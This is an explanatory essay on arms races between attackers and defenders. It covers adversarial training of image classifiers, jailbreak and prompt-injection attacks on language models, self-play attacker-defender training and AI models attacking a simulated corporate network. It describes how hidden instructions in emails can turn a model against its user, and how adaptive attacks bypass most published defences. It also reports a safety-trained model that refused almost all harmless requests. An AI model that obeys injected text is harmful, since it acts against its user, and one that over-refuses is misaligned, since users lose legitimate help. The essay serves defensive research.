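The human warriors serve as a held-out panel, since selection never depends on their results. Each run started from a human warrior that might also be on the panel, but one warrior out of 317 can change the score by only about 0.3 percentage points. The language model may also have seen some of the human warriors in training, since they came from public websites, but its poor results without search suggest that this did not help much.

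Part of the rise in generality may come from extra search. A champion in the tenth round builds on nine earlier rounds of search, while the specialists had only one round in total. A fair comparison would run one search with the same total effort against a single fixed target and check whether its generality also rises.

The average depends on which opponents are in the panel, and this panel is old and fixed. The average shows whether the champions can handle strategies that people have already invented, but not how they would do against an opponent that studies them.

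Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a broader conclusion in his newsletter *Import AI 440* (January 2026). He expects millions of AI agents to compete in areas such as cybersecurity and the economy, and to keep improving under that pressure. The Core War results support only part of this prediction. The evolved warriors did become more general, but the old champions they faced never adapted, and neither did the language model that wrote the warriors. The web summary of *Digital Red Queen* suggests letting many agents evolve at the same time as a next step.

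The Go experiments suggest also testing each finished champion by freezing it and evolving new warriors against it alone. The searches against single human warriors found a winner for 89 per cent of their targets within 1,000 steps, so specialists could probably beat many of the champions too. If later champions took more steps to beat than earlier ones, that would be evidence of progress that did not rely on the collection of human warriors.

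## Adversarial training and races between AI attackers and defenders

The Go attackers searched for weaknesses in a finished program. Adversarial training does this kind of search during training. At every step, an algorithm looks for inputs that defeat the current model, and the model learns from them. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mistake one object for another.

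### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training looks for the network weights θ that solve this problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size

x is an image, y is its correct label, and δ is the change an attacker makes to the image. ε is the most that any pixel may change. The loss L increases as the classifier's output f_θ(x + δ) gets further from y, and E is the average over the training images. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the loss in the inner part of the formula, and the defender chooses the classifier's parameters θ to minimize the average loss in the outer part.

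A hypothetical classifier with two inputs and the weights (2, −1) calculates the score 2x₁ − x₂ and labels a picture "cat" if the score is positive. A picture of a cat with the inputs (0.3, 0.2) scores 0.4. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the worst change is to (0.2, 0.3), which lowers the score to 0.1. The training step then adjusts the weights to do better on this changed picture. With the logistic loss, a common loss function, and a learning rate of 1, the new weights are about (2.10, −0.86). The original picture now scores 0.46, and the worst change lowers its score to 0.16 instead of 0.10.

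In a large network, the worst change to an input usually differs once the weights are updated, so the algorithm has to search for it again at every step. Because each search starts afresh, this attacker cannot lose old abilities or drift as a population of parasites can. But the search may miss the worst change.

### A model that learns to beat a weak attack

One calculation finds the worst change for the two-input classifier. In a neural network, the loss can rise and fall between the original picture and the largest allowed change, so strong attacks take several small steps. Each step adds a lot of computation to training, so many researchers have tried training with a single large step.

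*Fast is better than free* (2020) describes a failure it calls catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust model quickly falls to 0 per cent accuracy under a multi-step attack. Meanwhile, its accuracy against the single-step attack rises rapidly, as *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) notes. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came after 19 passes through the training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes.

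The invented figures below show how both accuracies can be correct. They give a model's loss on one picture as the change to it grows in the attack's direction.

| Size of the change, as a share of the limit | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the collapse | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Loss after the collapse | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The single-step attack measures the slope of the loss at the original picture and jumps straight to the limit on how much the picture may change. Before the collapse, it lands where the loss is highest. Afterwards, it lands where the loss is 0.1, so the model looks almost perfect, although a multi-step attack would find the loss of 3.0 halfway to the limit. Training penalized high loss only where the single-step attack landed, so the model lowered its loss there.

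He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, trace the collapse to what they call self-fitting. A single-step attack adds a change to a picture that carries information about the network used to compute it. The network learns to recognize this information, and its parts that recognize the picture itself lose influence.

This is local progress with a global decline, and testing against an outside opponent reveals it with little computation. *Fast is better than free* recommends periodically running a multi-step attack on a small batch of training images and stopping when accuracy suddenly drops. Training against stronger attacks also helps. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* found no collapse when the attack took two or more steps, and more steps could make the model more robust. However, He and colleagues showed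 that collapse can also occur in multi-step training, so extra steps probably make it less likely without ruling it out.

### Robust to one kind of change

Even a perfect search covers only the changes that the training objective allows. Two invented classifiers show why this matters. One uses 100 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01, and the other uses a single pixel with a weight of 0.5. Both give a picture a score of 0.2, and a score below zero would be a mistake. The table gives the scores after the worst change of each kind.

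| Classifier | Every pixel may change by 0.03 | One pixel may change by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses 100 pixels | 0.170 | 0.194 |
| Uses one pixel | 0.185 | −0.100 |

Training against small changes everywhere favours the second classifier, because its total weight is smaller. An attacker allowed to change one pixel a lot defeats it. That attack barely affects the first classifier, which looked slightly worse in training. An adversarially trained model can likewise become more robust to the kind of change it trained on and less robust to another.

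### A common yardstick for image classifiers

A researcher who designs both a defence and the attack that tests it can easily make the attack too weak. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every classifier with the same standard suite of attacks, AutoAttack. It reports robust accuracy, the percentage of test pictures that a classifier still gets right under attack. It also reports the result of the most damaging evaluation known, which may come from an attack designed for that particular classifier.

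The table shows selected entries from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard as of April 2026, with figures in per cent. The attacks may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3 per cent.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked, 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| Second-ranked (MeanSparse), 2024 | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
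| Stable Neural ODE, 2021 | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 |
| Multi-step adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| Fast adversarial training, 2020 | 83.34 | 43.21 | 43.21 |
| Verifiably robust network, 2020 | 44.73 | 32.64 | 32.64 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, 2020 | 79.28 | 18.50 | 7.40 |
| ClusTR, 2020 | 91.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary training | 94.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best robust accuracy rose from 44 per cent with the 2018 model to 74 per cent with the 2024 one. The pictures and the limit on changes to them stayed the same, so this is progress on a scale outside any one race. Much of it came from larger networks and more data. The top-ranked network trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. A 2024 method reaches 57 per cent without extra images and 68 per cent with 20 million of them, although the two networks also differ in shape. The attack still causes the best classifier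 to get an additional 20 pictures in 100 wrong. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a best robust accuracy of about 43 per cent.

Four published defences on the leaderboard, including ClusTR, have a robust accuracy below 1.5 per cent, hardly better than a network with no defence.

AutoAttack is itself a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can appear more robust against it than it really is. MeanSparse would rank first on AutoAttack alone, but another attack brings it down to second place. Other attacks also lower the Neural ODE network's score by seven points and k-Winners-Take-All's by more than half. RobustBench therefore flags results where AutoAttack may have overestimated robustness. The scores in its best-known column can only fall as researchers find better attacks, so they are upper limits on the classifiers' true robustness.

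The verifiably robust network's accuracy provably cannot fall below 32.24 per cent under any permitted change to the pictures, and attacks have reduced it to 32.64 per cent. Its true accuracy under attack lies between these two figures. This comes close to a direct measurement of global progress, but the network classifies fewer than half of the pictures correctly even without an attack.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

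Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get harmful content that the model should refuse to provide. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as an email, to make the model act against that user. Researchers often test defences on a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack is instead designed or optimized against the particular defence being tested.

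A defence can stop nearly all fixed attacks and still fail against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two defences that help a model keep to the user's instructions let through as little as 1 per cent of a standard benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95 per cent of adaptive ones. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

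Testing against a fixed list of attacks overstates a defence's security, partly because designers can see the list while they work on the defence. Such a test also counts each attack only once, while a real attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 60 attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Attackers who learn from their failures should do better.

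Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, so their results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much effort it takes. A defence that makes attacks take 100 times as much effort may be useful even if it eventually fails, so the Go researchers also measured how much computation a successful attack required.

Google's researchers tested their defences for the Gemini models against adaptive attacks for similar reasons, as explained in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) describes a test of seven defences, including some that Nasr and colleagues had also attacked. The defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50 per cent of adaptive ones. That figure comes from 40 cases selected because they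 were vulnerable, so it is a poor estimate of the average rate. The researchers also found that adversarial training stays brittle when its examples cover too few attack strategies, much as Go defenders learned to handle only the rings they had already seen.

Some defences limit what an attack can achieve instead of trying to recognize it. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system proven to stop text from an untrusted source from authorizing an action. No adaptive attacker got around this protection, even with full knowledge of the system. As with the verifiably robust image classifier, the guarantee covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only for the property proven. Whether injected text can distort an ordinary answer still has to be measured, and the adaptive test covered only 30 scenarios.

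Researchers can also use an adaptive search to compare successive models. Mitra (2026), in *Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs*, ran the same automated search against four generations of Google's Gemma models. It succeeded in 45.5 per cent of attempts against Gemma 2 and 68.7 per cent against the newer Gemma 3. The models differed in size and the search ran only three times per model, but the result gives reason not to assume that each release is safer than the last.

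### Training attackers and defenders together

If defences fail because their training attacks stood still, researchers can let the attacker learn too. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Liu, Jiang and colleagues make one language model play both sides. As attacker, it rewrites a request so that the defender is likely to handle it wrongly. As defender, it answers the rewritten request. A separate model judges the answer, and the attacker loses whatever the defender gains:

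min over π_A, max over π_D, of E[ r(y_A, y_D) ]

π_A and π_D are the two strategies, y_A is the attacker's request, y_D is the defender's answer, and r is a reward between −1 and 1.

At a Nash equilibrium between an attacker and a defender, the defender provably answers every request safely, assuming that a plain refusal earns zero. Since the defender could always refuse, its average reward at an equilibrium is at least zero. If any request led to a negative reward, the attacker could gain by sending only that request and pushing the average below zero, but at an equilibrium neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Every answer must therefore earn at least zero, which means the judge rates it as safe.

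The proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates a response as safe. A defender that refused everything would also meet this standard, so the training includes harmless requests and penalizes the defender for refusing them. Another training method almost eliminated harmful answers from one Llama model, but the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 92 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

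The table shows the percentage of disguised harmful requests that succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on four fixed benchmarks. Training for both trained versions also included ordinary conversations, to preserve their general abilities.

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 74 | 51 | 37 |
| WildGuardTest | 17 | 12 | 8 |
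| HarmBench | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Do Anything Now | 22 | 10 | 11 |

Self-play did better on three of the four tests. The largest gain was on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the plain requests for training. The defender that trained only on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect in training but did worse on outside tests, a mild version of catastrophic overfitting. The attacker also benefited from training against a changing defender. Against a fixed defender, 86 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic, while in self-play no tactic exceeded 30 per cent.

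Liu and colleagues also tested three attack methods that the defender had not faced in self-play. The strongest, which plans an attack over a whole conversation, succeeded against 76 per cent of targets before self-play and 66 per cent afterwards. For a smaller Qwen model, the rate fell only from 88 to 80 per cent. The success rates of the other two methods against the larger model fell by between a third and a half. The defender therefore improved against new attacks, but it remained far from the equilibrium in the proof.

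*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolves attacks against a guardrail, a separate model that screens requests before they reach a chatbot. The attacker keeps an explicit archive of strategies and adds new ones that pass a test. The researchers argue that earlier systems, which stored the attacker's skill in a network's weights, risked forgetting attacks that used to work. The guardrail continues training from its previous version and learns from both harmful and harmless requests in disguised form.

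They then ran a small master tournament between saved attackers and guardrails, labelled by the number of strategies in the pool. The 150-strategy attacker got past the 50-strategy guardrail in 84 per cent of attempts, and later guardrails resisted earlier attackers better, so both sides made historical progress.

In a stronger test, the researchers used families of attacks that they had kept out of training. These attacks succeeded 54 per cent of the time against the 50-strategy guardrail and 26 per cent against the 200-strategy one. When the pool stayed at 50 strategies throughout, the final success rate was 49 per cent. When the attacker kept evolving but got no feedback from the current guardrail, the rate was 38 per cent. Continued evolution and feedback both seem to have helped the guardrail generalize.

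On nine fixed benchmarks, the final guardrail recognized 95 per cent of harmful requests on average. A version trained on a fixed set of examples from the strongest attacker recognized 90 per cent, and the model both started from recognized 85 per cent. About half of the improvement was therefore possible without coevolution. When trained without harmless requests, the guardrail blocked more harmful ones, but it allowed only 25 per cent of the harmless requests on one difficult benchmark, compared with 80 per cent when its training included them.

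The 95 per cent score still comes from fixed tests. Qi and colleagues report that their attacker succeeded more than 92 per cent of the time against the defenders from two earlier projects that also trained attackers and defenders together. Those defenders had done well against the attackers they trained with, as the last Go defender had before it met a new attacker. A fair test of this guardrail would be to let a new attacker from another laboratory study the finished version and then attack it.

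### Attackers' progress on a fixed network

Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity usually share no training loop, judge or final score. But the attacking side can be measured against a fixed standard, because governments and companies test how well AI models attack simulated networks.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its hardest simulated network to date in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive research. Specialists reviewed its security design, and nobody planted a route for attackers to find. The models had to gain administrative control of the network's research section without human help. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve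 hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

As recently as April 2026, the notable result was that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had solved an easier AISI simulation with weak defences and a planted route. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

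These gains are absolute in the sense that the network did not change between models. Twelve successes in twelve runs do not show that the model always succeeds, since a model with a 78 per cent success rate would also succeed in all twelve about 5 per cent of the time. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to chance.

The test was limited by its target's weak defences. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team to notice an intrusion and respond, and its software lacked recent updates. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to work to access. However, AISI expects that more money, better tools or human guidance would improve the results, and calls them "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had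 switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.

Zero Energy is in effect a defender that does not change, like the frozen prey that Nolfi and Floreano evolved new predators against. Success against it shows that attackers have become more capable, but not that real organisations have become less secure, because real defenders also change and can use the same models.

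### Who finds the flaw first

In matching pennies, a player who has to show a coin first loses. Defenders are often in that position, as when a company releases a program or a chatbot that attackers can then study for as long as they like. In the adversarial training objective, too, the attacker chooses δ after the defender has fixed θ. In Liu and colleagues' objective, the defender chooses after the attacker. The order makes no difference at an equilibrium where both sides can randomize, but it does matter for a defence that has not reached one.

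Software developers see their code before anyone else, including attackers, which gives them one chance to find and fix flaws before release. After release, a flaw is exposed from the day an attacker discovers it until users install a fix. The table shows that exposure time multiplied by the number of flaws, using invented figures.

| Situation | Flaws attackers discover per year | Days until a fix is installed | Days of exposure per year |
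|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 30 | 300 |
| AI finds flaws ten times as fast | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| AI finds flaws ten times as fast, users install fixes within a day | 100 | 1 | 100 |

Finding flaws faster hurts defenders if fixing them stays slow, even if both sides find flaws equally fast. If fixing speeds up enough, defenders end up safer than at the start. This is why the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days and to disconnect old systems they cannot update, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so organisations that delay installing it may become easier targets than before.

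AI systems can both find software flaws and write fixes for them. In the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 fixes. The systems still fixed fewer flaws than they found, and these figures don't include the slower work of testing a fix and persuading thousands of organisations to install it.

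Defenders may also get the best models first, because the companies that build them can restrict who uses them. Attackers can run open-weight models, which anyone can download, without restrictions, but AISI estimates that recent ones only match the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports AISI's view that abilities like those of the Astra models may reach open-weight models in 2027. The head start helps only defenders who use it to find and repair flaws in their systems.

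### Does the stock of flaws shrink?

Whether defenders gain in the long run depends partly on whether software runs out of flaws. If developers find and fix a fraction f of the existing flaws each year and introduce n new ones, the stock S changes as follows:

S next year = (1 − f) × S + n

The stock of unfixed flaws settles at n/f, where n is the number of new flaws a year and f is the share of the stock fixed each year. With 100 new flaws a year and a fifth of the stock fixed, it settles at 500. If AI tools raise the share fixed to a half, it falls to 200. But if developers also use AI to write three times as much code with the same density of flaws, n rises to 300 and the stock settles at 600, which is more than without AI.

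The older evidence is mildly encouraging. In 2006 Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter published a study of 7.5 years of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system developed with unusual care for security. Of 140 reported flaws, 62 per cent had been in the code since the study's starting point. The rate at which people reported these old flaws fell significantly over time, as we would expect if unchanged code slowly runs out of flaws. But it took more than two and a half years for people to report half of them.

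Fixing flaws also helps only if defenders fix the ones attackers know about. In 2017 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, studied a private collection of undisclosed flaws and estimated that outsiders publicly disclosed only about 6 per cent of them within a year, so defenders were mostly finding different flaws. If both sides now search with similar AI models, they may find the same flaws more often, which would make each fix more valuable and more urgent to install.

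### The case for each side

People who expect defenders to gain argue that one fix protects everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to find a way into each target. Developers can also search their own source code for flaws before release, and the number of flaws in stable code can fall permanently. This resembles the adaptation of Lenski's bacteria to a constant environment more than a parasite's cycle with its host, because a repaired flaw stays repaired if nobody changes the code. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says that the tools and standards that can protect the UK already exist, and that the urgency of using them is new.

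People who expect attackers to gain the advantage point to how slowly organisations change. An attacker needs only one route in, while defenders have to guard all of them, including old systems and badly configured ones that software updates can't fix. The life-dinner principle would favour defenders, who usually have more to lose, but an organisation that has never suffered a serious attack may feel little pressure to prepare. Haigh pointed out that Zero Energy may well have been better protected than many real networks. The NCSC warns in its news release *Cyber chief* that years of "tech on the cheap" have exposed British organisations to AI that can uncover longstanding weaknesses. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department.

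The two views are compatible if attackers gain during a transition and defenders gain after it. The length of the transition depends more on how fast developers fix flaws than on how fast flaws are found, and it may never end, because developers keep writing new code.

Counts of attacks or flaws would not settle the matter. A rise in reported flaws may mean that software has become worse or that the search has improved, just as more repaired shells among fossil snails could mean more attacks or tougher shells. Better evidence would include the time between discovery and repair across many organisations, and the rate at which the best current tools find new flaws in unchanged code. AISI could also run the same attacking model twice on the same network, with and without an AI system defending the network. This would begin to test whether a model could evade a capable security team, which Haigh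 cautions the Zero Energy results do not show.
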